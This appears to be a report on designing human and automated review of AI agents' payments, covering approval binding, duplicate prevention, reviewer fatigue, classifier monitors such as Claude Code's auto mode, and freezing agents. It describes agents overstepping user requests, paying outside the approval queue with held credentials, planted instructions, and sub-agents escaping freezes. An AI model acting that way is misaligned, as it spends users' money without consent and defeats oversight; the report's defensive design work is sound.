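2. *The reviewer decided under the right rules.* When the transaction begins, the software fixes the version of the company's policy and the state of the approval records. The decision has to refer to both.
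3. *The payment is identical to the approved one.* The approval contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the payment's details that changes if any detail changes. If the reviewer edits the amount, the approval records hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. *Any shortcut is valid.* Software may reuse an earlier approval only if the circumstances match and the earlier reviewer's authority is still good. It must also write a new record that leads back to the original decision. If an automatic rule approves the payment instead, that rule's own checks must pass.

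The contract doesn't replace the fresh check of the facts. Because the contract fixes the policy at the start, a payment that entered the queue on Wednesday could still go to a supplier that the company removes from its approved list on Thursday. A company that tightens its rules should also cancel or re-examine the payments already in the queue.

The evidence for the design is limited. The part that checks approval routes made no errors on 999 artificial workflows, some of which had a missing, wrong or incomplete approval. This tests the algorithm but doesn't show whether an attacker could bypass the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 271,035 records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, none of which involved payments.

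Those records do show that skipping reviews can be risky. Reusing decisions from matching cases would have avoided 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, but in about 38% of those cases the reused decision differed from the person's actual one. Under a rule that let short, supposedly low-risk translations skip review, the outcome differed from the person's decision in about 63% of the extra cases. With payments, reusing an approval could also pay a duplicate invoice, which can match the approved one perfectly. A company that wants fewer reviews of a monthly bill would do better to approve a schedule with a fixed payee, amount and number of payments.

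This arrangement depends on keeping the credential away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents can often access their user's credentials, and they leave that problem to whoever deploys the agent. The Mercury agent described earlier has a working card number, so it could also pay without going through a queue. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes one remedy for agents that manage computer systems. The agent has no direct network route to the systems it changes, so it must go through a gateway that checks the details of each request.

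Even a perfect adapter proves only that a valid approval covers the payment. The reviewer may still have approved a fraudulent invoice.

### Paying exactly once

A payment can go out twice if two processes pick up the same approval, for example when a reviewer taps "approve" on both a phone and a laptop. The standard protection is an atomic claim, a single database operation that changes the record from "approved" to "in progress" and can succeed for only one process. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026), an account of a working trading agent, reports that a security review found this flaw in the agent's order queue before the code went live.

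Retries after a lost connection also cause duplicate payments, unless every attempt has the same identifier, called an idempotency key. A bank that supports these keys recognises the retry and doesn't pay again. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record, so all retries of one approval have the same key. If the bank doesn't support these keys, the software has to look up the payment's status before it tries again.

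Restarting the agent's program creates a similar risk. *Human-in-the-loop patterns* (2026), a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a tool that stops an agent's program at a step that needs approval and later reruns it from the beginning. The tool reads the results of completed steps from a log instead of repeating them. Without the log, approving an agent's third payment could send the first two again.

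Software can also record a payment that never happened. AllPath's broker once replied with a success code but no order number, and the agent's software recorded the order as submitted. This used up five trading rules, each of which could fire only once, on trades that didn't exist. The operator found the error by reading the trading journal, and the software now treats a reply without an order number as a failure.

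### Deadlines and failing closed

Cloudflare's example for expense claims waits up to seven days for a decision. It sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 hours, and ends in an error if nobody has answered by then. That schedule would be too slow for the packaging bill, which has to make the bank's last ACH cutoff on Friday. The deadline for reviewing a payment should be based on when that payment is due, and should leave enough time to find another reviewer.

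Failing closed has to be explicit in the code. Cloudflare's timeout example checks whether an approval came back and raises an error if none did. The guide's basic example processes the expense after the wait without that check. A developer who copies it should confirm that an expired wait can't lead to a payment.

An approval also needs to expire. AllPath sends the operator a link for each decision. The link expires after 24 hours and works only once, even if the order then fails. If the agent revises a proposal during a chat with the operator, the software cancels the old draft's link so that the operator can't apply an outdated version from an old notification. The software cancelled the links for three drafts this way on September 8, 2026.

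Refusing a payment isn't always the safe choice, though. AllPath's limits on order value never block the agent from closing an options position, because closing reduces risk and a block could trap the operator in a losing trade. For a company, a similar case might be an insurance premium that keeps its cover in force. The software still shouldn't release such a payment just because no reviewer has responded, but it can call a second reviewer hours earlier than it would for an ordinary bill.

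### What the reviewer needs to see

Cloudflare advises developers to show every detail of the proposed action. Its own sample code shows how easily one goes missing, because it sets the amount in the list of pending approvals to zero and leaves the developer to supply the real figure. For a supplier payment, a useful screen would include at least the following:

| On the screen | What it can reveal |
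|---|---|
| Account number, beside the one last paid | A fraudster's change of bank details |
| Amount, beside the purchase order | An inflated or misread invoice |
| Recent payments to the same supplier | A duplicate |
| Where the agent got the instruction | Text planted by an attacker |
| The rule that held the payment | What the reviewer should check first |
| Payment method and time of finality | Whether anyone could undo a mistake |

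The software should generate these details when the reviewer opens the case, because they may have changed since the original proposal. In AllPath's demonstration, a rule to buy $2,000 of AMD shares below $155 triggered at $154.62, but the price had risen 6.2% to $164.15 by the time of the review. The approval screen shows both prices, the percentage change and the number of shares the money would now buy. A reviewer who saw only the original proposal would not know that the price was now above the $155 limit.

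The delay also affected AllPath's simulated trades. The agent noted that approvals taking roughly 20 to 120 minutes had made trades in volatile shares miss their intended prices. A rule to sell Micron shares above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, and a rule to buy below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034. In response, the agent treated its price triggers as accurate only to within about 1%. A limit order, which executes only at a stated price or better, would have prevented both trades.

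AllPath regenerates the screen each time someone opens it, while *Guarded Commits* stores a fixed copy of the evidence. A payment queue needs both, so the software should build the screen from current data, save exactly what it showed, and compare that copy with the latest data before releasing the payment. If the supplier's bank details changed after the reviewer opened the page, the payment goes back to the queue. The saved copy also lets an auditor see what information the reviewer had, although it won't include a phone call to the supplier unless the reviewer makes a note of it.

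### Signed mandates and approval in advance

A merchant can't see a customer's review queue, so it needs other proof that the customer agreed to an agent's purchase. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, provides that proof through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the customer has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the customer's wallet, the card network and the payment processor what the agent may pay.

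If the customer is present, the merchant first signs the final basket and price. The customer then sees them on an approval screen and signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so a thief can't use the approval for a different basket. The approval screen must run on predictable code with no AI model involved. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* bases such precautions on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from planting instructions in what an agent reads. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

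A customer can also approve a purchase in advance and be absent when the agent makes it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 and two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. The agent states its interpretation of the request, and the customer confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint. The customer's signature creates an *open* mandate, which contains limits and names the agent allowed to use it. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a *closed* mandate for that exact basket. The wallet and the merchant each check the closed mandate against the limits in the open one.

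The limits can cover the payee, the items, the amount, the dates, a total budget and how often the agent may pay. A company could approve twelve monthly payments to one supplier with one signature. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a limit that the checking software doesn't recognise counts as failed. The merchant or wallet can then ask the customer to approve the exact purchase, which turns the advance approval into an ordinary hold.

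Some wishes can't be written as these limits. Software can check a price limit of $1,000, but AP2 has no standard limit for "near the main stage". Someone has to turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets or leave the choice to the agent. Units can also cause errors. AP2 defines the amount limit in cents, but its example sets a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that followed the definition would read that as about one dollar.

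An open mandate also creates a new way to pay twice, because an agent could use it for two baskets that both satisfy the limits. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again until it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But for a one-off purchase, AP2 permits wallets and card networks to reject overlapping attempts without requiring them to, so much of the protection depends on the agent's side. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. A wallet that keeps its own record of used mandates would be safer still, since it wouldn't have to rely on the agent's software.

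Advance approval, like any other approval, can become outdated. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last an hour. But an agent waiting for a pair of shoes to get cheaper may wait weeks, and the customer may buy another pair in the meantime. AP2 therefore advises agents to give customers a way to manage their active mandates, and to notify them even of purchases made without their involvement.

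Card issuers often don't know what a consumer told an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to look it up.

### AllPath with and without prior approval

AllPath ran the same agent first with human approval and then without it, so it offers a rare comparison of the two. The agent has traded American shares and options since August 2026, at real market prices but with simulated money. Each strategy is a file that states the reasons for a position, the rules for buying and selling, the agent's level of authority, and whether the strategy is active. Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Every night, an AI model reviews the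 day and may propose changes to the strategies.

The comparison therefore concerns changes to trading rules more than individual orders. Zhang reports these results for the changes that came from the nightly review:

| | Human approval, August 11–27 | Automatic, August 27–October 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 6 | 56 |
| Rejected before taking effect | 2 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to decision or effect | Median 8.8 hours | About 2 minutes or less |
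| Rules the operator later removed | Not reported | 11 of the 19 added, after a median of 8 days |

Under human approval, the fastest decision took 11 minutes and the slowest took 80.7 hours, including a weekend. One approved change fixed a serious mistake in a strategy for Nvidia shares. The strategy was meant to stop buying once the shares reached 12% of the portfolio, but the limit was entered as "12" while the position was measured as a decimal, with the whole portfolio counted as 1. The limit could therefore never take effect. The nightly review found the error, and the operator approved the correction.

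The two rejected proposals had passed every automatic check. In both, chip shares had risen above the prices at which the agent planned to buy, and the agent proposed buying nearer the current price. The operator believed the industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall. Software that checks limits and file formats can't settle a disagreement about when to buy.

On the evening of August 27, the operator let changes from the nightly review take effect automatically if they passed the software's checks. The checks rejected none of the 56 changes, but they did keep the agent from giving itself more authority or switching off a strategy, because a proposal may not alter those parts of the file. A circuit breaker would have restored the need for human approval if the account had fallen too far below its peak. Changes the agent proposed in conversation with the operator always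 needed approval. Of 57 such proposals, the operator approved 53 and rejected one. The other three were the outdated drafts that the software cancelled.

The operator still reviewed the automatic changes, but the 11 removals came between 1 and 17 days after the agent had added the rules. Four of the removals involved the same rule for selling options, which the agent added to four strategies on August 31 and the operator removed from all four on September 8. Zhang points out that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, since the operator may have reorganised a strategy for other reasons.

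In the trial's most worrying failure, which no check caught, all four live strategies stayed marked as drafts for days. AllPath doesn't monitor drafts, so their stop-loss rules, which sell a share once it falls to a set price, were inactive, while every screen showed the strategies as normal. The operator found the problem by hand. AllPath now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on such strategies and shows when it last checked prices. A payment queue could fail the same way if the rule that sends payments to it stopped running, because reviewers would see an empty queue, just as they do when no payment needs review.

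Another screen showed the time an order was submitted as if it were the time of the trade. The operator believed an order sent on Monday at 4:27 p.m. had gone through, but it executed on Tuesday at 9:34 a.m. A payment screen should therefore distinguish "approved", "sent" and "settled".

The trial is too small to show which arrangement is safer. Its only operator is also the paper's first author, and explained the two rejections from memory. No real money was at stake, and people may review more carefully, or more anxiously, when it is. The two periods came one after the other, in different markets. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue, and the operator approved 11 of them. The circuit breaker never tripped, so the trial didn't test it.

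### Approving before or reviewing afterwards

AllPath's figures still illustrate the drawback of each kind of review. Prior approval delayed a change by a median of 8.8 hours, though the two changes that the operator disliked never took effect. After-the-fact review removed the delay, but the rules that the operator later deleted had been live for a median of eight days. If a company's agent wrongly set up a daily payment of $400, a reviewer at that pace would find it after about $3,200 had gone out.

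The rejection of two of six proposals and the removal of 11 of 19 rules don't show that either method catches more errors. The two figures measure different things, and nobody established which proposals or rules were mistakes. A later reviewer can also see how a rule worked in practice, while someone approving it in advance has only the proposal and the agent's argument for it.

Review after a payment is made also has to happen while the payment can still be reversed. After an eight-day delay, a card purchase can still be disputed for months, but it is usually too late to reverse an ACH transfer. Deleting a faulty rule doesn't recover the money the agent has already spent under it.

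A company can therefore require prior approval for anything that widens the agent's authority, such as a new payee, a higher limit or a recurring payment. These changes are rare enough that a wait of several hours seldom matters, and each can affect many later payments. Small payments to known suppliers can go out first and be reviewed afterwards. That review needs a set date, unlike in AllPath, where the operator had no set time to review the automatic changes. For ACH payments, a check on the next working day would leave several days to reverse a duplicate.

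## How often reviewers catch a bad payment

The worked example has so far assumed that a reviewer catches two of every three wrong payments. Measured figures for payments are scarce. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system, assumes that its analysts refuse 85% of payments from hijacked accounts, but only 55% of those that a fraudster has talked the customer into making. It also assumes that they wrongly refuse 3% of good payments.

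Most of the measurements come from people supervising agents on tasks other than payments. In three experiments from 2026, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad actions they saw, depending on the task and on what the screen showed them.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier allows or blocks each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that supported the change.

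A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

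The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change with session length. Testers who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner, which may explain some of the decline.

Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

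| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That 5% is well below their overall rate, so these commands were probably harder for people too. Running a command only if both approved it would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many routine ones. The figure alone is weak evidence, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of payments in a queue where 99 of 100 are fine. The experiment is more informative because the vendor knew which command was dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against reading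 repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

Many people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed every action automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Similarly, a finance manager who raises the review limit to $10,000 to stop the notifications lets payments below that amount through without review.

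### How far the result carries over to payments

Payment reviewers may do better than Anthropic's testers for several reasons. The prompts interrupted the testers while they were trying to write code, whereas a payment reviewer's job is to review. The testers also had none of their own money or projects at stake. Finally, a payment reviewer can compare an invoice with a purchase order, while a command may be hard to interpret without technical knowledge.

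Other differences suggest that payment reviewers would catch less than the testers did. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but a fraudster designs an invoice to look normal. The testers also knew that someone was watching. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and its account of the experiment gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so either could have scored 100% by blocking everything. The result probably applies better to an owner who approves payments on a phone between meetings than to a trained accounts clerk.

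If reviewers in the worked example did no better than the testers, the $1,000 limit would stop about 10% of wrong payments, compared with 50% under the earlier assumption. A five-minute review would pay for itself only on payments above about $2,450, up from $500.

A second experiment did include purchases. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action stopped 60% of these excess actions. The task didn't call for travel insurance or an airport lounge pass, but about a third of them approved the $12 insurance and about a third approved the $25 pass.

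Some participants may have wanted the insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. No real money was at stake, and two minutes is too short to show much fatigue. Still, the 60% figure is close to the two-thirds in the worked example, and the participants weren't interrupting other work to answer.

### Modelling a reviewer who tires

In Turan's simulation, where escalating everything let more harm through than a narrower rule did, a reviewer's reliability *r* depends on *ℓ*, the number of cases the reviewer has handled:

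*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*<sub>min</sub>, 1 − *s* × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of cases they can handle before tiring. Beyond that number, reliability falls by *s* with each case until it reaches a minimum of *r*<sub>min</sub>. Turan sets *s* to 0.02 and *r*<sub>min</sub> to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 therefore catches every dangerous action up to the 50th case, 80% at the 60th, and 20% from the 90th onwards.

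Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scored each action for risk. Actions that scored above a cutoff went to the reviewer, and the simulation varied the cutoff.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
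| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions leaves dangerous ones unreviewed, and escalating too many tires the reviewer. The percentages are high because the AI scored risk poorly on such hard cases.

We can use the same formula to compare three rules for the worked example. Suppose each reviewer can review 50 cases a day and wrong payments arrive evenly through the day.

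| Payments held | Reviewers | Cases per reviewer | Coverage | Average reliability | Wrong payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000, with a new payee or no matching order | 1 | 60 | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| All over $1,000 | 3 | 100 | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| All payments | 3 | 667 | 100% | 28% | 28% |

The middle rule stops the most wrong payments, and reviewing everything stops the fewest. With a capacity of 25, the middle rule's lead over the narrowest rule shrinks to about two percentage points (42% against 40%), and the middle rule needs three reviewers instead of one.

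Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the advantage of escalating less follows from that assumption. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue might explain the fall from there to 5%, but not the low starting rate, so a company that only shortened the queue would leave the larger problem in place.

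According to Turan, the analysis doesn't apply to areas such as bank fraud, where the truth usually comes out later. There, a company can measure people and software against the known outcome and use whichever predicts better. Many payment errors also come to light later. For example, a duplicate eventually shows up in the supplier's statement. With three wrong payments in the queue each day, a company would have about 60 cases after a month of working days, which it could use to estimate how its reviewers' reliability changes during a shift.

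### Two Citigroup errors

Banks have relied on warnings and second checks for decades, and two errors at Citigroup show how both can fail. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reconstructs the first error almost minute by minute.

On May 2, 2022, a London trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order worth $444 billion. The trader then checked one figure that should have shown the order's total value. The data feed behind it had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number.

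At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader didn't scroll down and overrode every warning that could be overridden. Two kinds of hard block, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion of the order. A confirmation window then appeared for a sale of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Further automatic controls stopped most of the rest, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

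People watching the trades did no better. The system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the desk on duty, covering for absent colleagues, didn't escalate them. A separate monitoring team saw only eight of those alerts because its software filtered out the rest. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The FCA criticised both the design of the pop-up and the lack of a hard block covering the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and the London desk added one at $4 billion within two weeks of the error. The equivalent for a payment queue is a limit above which no reviewer can approve a payment alone. If the screen can't calculate a total, it should also show an error and disable the approve button, because a plausible wrong number is more likely to mislead a reviewer than a blank.

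In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Fortune (2025), a payments employee missed the mistake, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it was processed. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry was posted, and Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later.

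Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, reports that no money left the bank. Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped a payment of that size. An internal report counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion that year, down from 13 the year before. In 2020, Citigroup sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of a $7.8 million interest payment, and a two-year legal battle followed.

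In both cases, the person who noticed the error was looking at something other than the approval screen. The third employee saw the account balances, and the trader in 2022 saw a wrong and quickly growing figure in a separate system that measures risk.

### Reviewing fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks also employ people to review alerts about possible crime, which is closer to payment review than coding is. In its *Final Notice* (2025), the FCA fined Monzo, a British online bank, £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime. In the first half of 2019, staff closed 45% of monitoring alerts as "undecided" without escalating them, according to *Monzo Fine*, a summary by the compliance software company SteelEye. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the reviewers were poorly trained and under-resourced.

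The figure shows how an overloaded queue can look as if it is working. It doesn't measure how often reviewers were wrong, because nobody knows how many of those alerts involved crime. A payment queue should have no "undecided" option that closes a case and releases the money.

Better alerts can help reviewers more than extra effort. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts. When a machine-learning model replaced fixed rules, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share worth pursuing rose from 61% to over 89%. Useful alerts therefore rose from about 130 a month to roughly 270. Analysts said AI-written case summaries made the alerts easier to sort.

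At least six in ten of those alerts were useful even before the change, compared with one in 100 held payments in the worked example. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026), Patrick Hall of George Washington University argues that people who check something every day and never find a fault stop paying attention. The article also reports that 34% of 230 American bank professionals surveyed named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety measures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of using one's own judgement.

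### Fewer cases with better evidence

According to Turan's model, reviewers should do better with fewer cases, but they didn't in Yan's experiment. In a second group, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. A third group set rules in advance for actions such as spending and deleting. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

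These sessions were short, so they are weak evidence of how someone reviewing 100 payments a day would perform. But they suggest that a person who gets fewer requests won't automatically examine each one more carefully.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which what the reviewer saw made a larger difference. The 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions involving email, documents and purchasing, half of them bad. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

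Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a linked summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

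Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. The benefit of the summary is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the problem depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 actions with the log and the same number with the summary.

Better evidence also made the volunteers refuse more good actions. At the rates in the table, switching from the screen with the least evidence to the one with the most would catch about one more of the three wrong payments in the worked example's daily queue, but it would raise the number of good payments refused from 25 to 42 a day. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer payments of both kinds, good and bad, because half the actions the volunteers saw were bad.

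Training people to watch for automation bias can make them distrust AI too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that the European Union's rules on awareness of this bias could lead people to discount good AI output. To detect this, a company needs to count the good payments its reviewers refuse as well as the wrong ones they approve.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, but people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different approach, so the rejection rates don't show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

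For payments, a plan might be a list of the week's invoices, which a manager approves on Monday. Someone who sees the whole list can notice that it contains the same $400 packaging bill twice or that the total is double last week's, neither of which is visible when each payment is a separate request. But a changed account number in row 43 is as easy to miss as the warnings below line 18 of Citigroup's pop-up. So the list should start with whatever has changed since last week, and any payment with new bank details should still get its own review.

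As with any other approval, the software still has to compare each payment with the approved list before releasing it.

### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer catches two-thirds of wrong payments and a second independently catches two-thirds of the rest, together they catch 89%. At the earlier cost of $3.33 a review and the same one-in-100 error rate, a second review would pay for itself on payments above $1,500. If the second reviewer catches only a third of what the first one missed, the threshold rises to $3,000.

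The $81 trillion credit shows that two reviewers may not be independent. Two people who read the same screen can make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other to be careful. A second reviewer is more useful when given different evidence. One person could compare the invoice with the purchase order, while the other checks the bank details against the supplier's file without seeing the first decision. Someone outside the queue could also check account balances daily, the kind of check that worked at Citigroup.

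American Banker reports other suggestions from the consultant Leigh Coney, such as rotating reviewers between teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for missed errors, and planting known errors to see who finds them. Coney also proposes asking reviewers how confident they are. High confidence with low accuracy would indicate that they trust the system too much.

### The case for an automated first reviewer

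In Anthropic's experiment, automated review scored far higher than people did. It also doesn't tire, and it is fast enough not to delay most payments. It could also check the 1,700 daily payments in the worked example that are too small to justify a person's time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier, which had two stages. The first gave a fast yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking, and the second reasoned through whatever the first had flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, and the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

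If those rates held for payments, a classifier checking all 2,000 payments a day would flag about 11, including about 3 wrong payments. Reviewers now have to read 300 cases to see that many wrong payments. No one has shown that the rates hold for payments, and the 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier with artificial examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

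An automated reviewer can refuse payments, approve the harmless ones or advise a person, and its value depends on which it does. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an email security product that closes cases it judges harmless, so analysts see only the suspicious ones. Participants in the trial are told that its "not malicious" verdicts are right about 95% of the time. That accuracy would be useless in the worked example's queue, where approving every payment unread is right 99% of the time. The relevant figure is the share of wrong payments that the software would approve.

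Flagging suspicious cases with software can also lose much of its benefit when a person makes the final decision. Yan's AI model sent all 7 unrequested actions to users, who approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all 7, but also 3 of the 11 actions users needed. Automatic refusal therefore suits payments that clearly break a rule, while doubtful ones need a person who can see why the software flagged them.

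People also differ in how well they check a machine's advice. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports with the help of AI suggestions. Their attitudes towards AI predicted success better than their demographics. A company that gives reviewers AI advice should therefore measure each reviewer's results separately, since the average may hide people who accept nearly all of the advice.

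### The case against relying on it

Anthropic's classifier is itself a Claude model, so if the agent misreads an invoice, the classifier may misread it in the same way. A classifier that accepts one faulty invoice will also probably accept every similar one, whereas a tired clerk might miss one duplicate and catch the next.

Using software from different developers may not prevent shared errors. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five automated approaches on 1,247 computer security alerts, and all five missed the same 26 attacks. A redesigned system escalated 23 of the 26, so at least some shared errors come from how a system investigates a case and can be fixed.

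Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which protects it from instructions planted there. This is a serious drawback for payments, because a classifier that can't see the invoice can't tell whether the amount is right. Ordinary code could extract the supplier, amount and account number and compare them with the company's records, without giving the classifier the rest of the document.

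In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. It might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. A payment classifier with this weakness could treat a manager's approval of March's invoice as approval of April's, even if April's was three times as large. *Guarded Commits* ties each approval to one exact payment, so a classifier would not have to judge what the approval covers.

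Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. Its engineers call the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August 2026 announcement, which reports that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the finding if careful reviewers catch many more dangerous commands than the testers did, but the experiment didn't test careful review.

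A company that wants both kinds of review could use fixed rules to refuse impossible amounts and exact duplicates, and a classifier to check everything else. People would then review payments that are large, hard to reverse or not clearly classified. For the unclear cases, Hossain and colleagues suggest telling the reviewer exactly which evidence is missing. A clerk who reads "no purchase order found for this $1,800 invoice" knows what to check, and can phone the supplier on a number the company already has.

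## What a freeze should stop, who triggers it and how it is lifted

Rejecting a duplicate invoice stops one payment. If the agent starts duplicating every invoice, or an attacker takes it over, the company has to stop the agent itself. The company should decide beforehand how much else may stop with it.

### How much to stop

Suppose the agent in the worked example makes 120 of its 200 hourly payments by ACH, 50 by card and 30 by instant transfer. Freezing its card stops the 50 card payments, but the other 150, worth $60,000 an hour, continue.

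| Scope of the freeze | What can still go out | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | Payments by the agent's other cards, keys and accounts | Someone has copied a card number |
| One agent and its sub-agents | Payments by staff and other agents, and charges that merchants start themselves | The agent is faulty or hijacked |
| One account | Payments from other accounts | Money is leaving and nobody knows how |
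| One payee | Payments to everyone else, including the same fraudster under another name | A supplier's bank details look wrong |
| One asset | Payments in other currencies, trades in other shares | A price feed or a stablecoin has failed |
| A whole platform | Payments made outside the platform | The same fault affects many agents |

A freeze can easily miss sub-agents, the agents to which an agent has handed part of a job, and they may keep working after it stops. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large networks of agents, that a system needs to track every process an agent has started or delegated so that overseers can stop those too. AESP, the open-source payment software described earlier, makes sub-agents easy to list because the owner has to sign a certificate for each one. But Wang describes a freeze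 as a command for one agent, so a company with several levels of sub-agents should check that its freeze reaches all of them. AESP does limit the damage from a sub-agent that the freeze misses, because it deducts the sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget.

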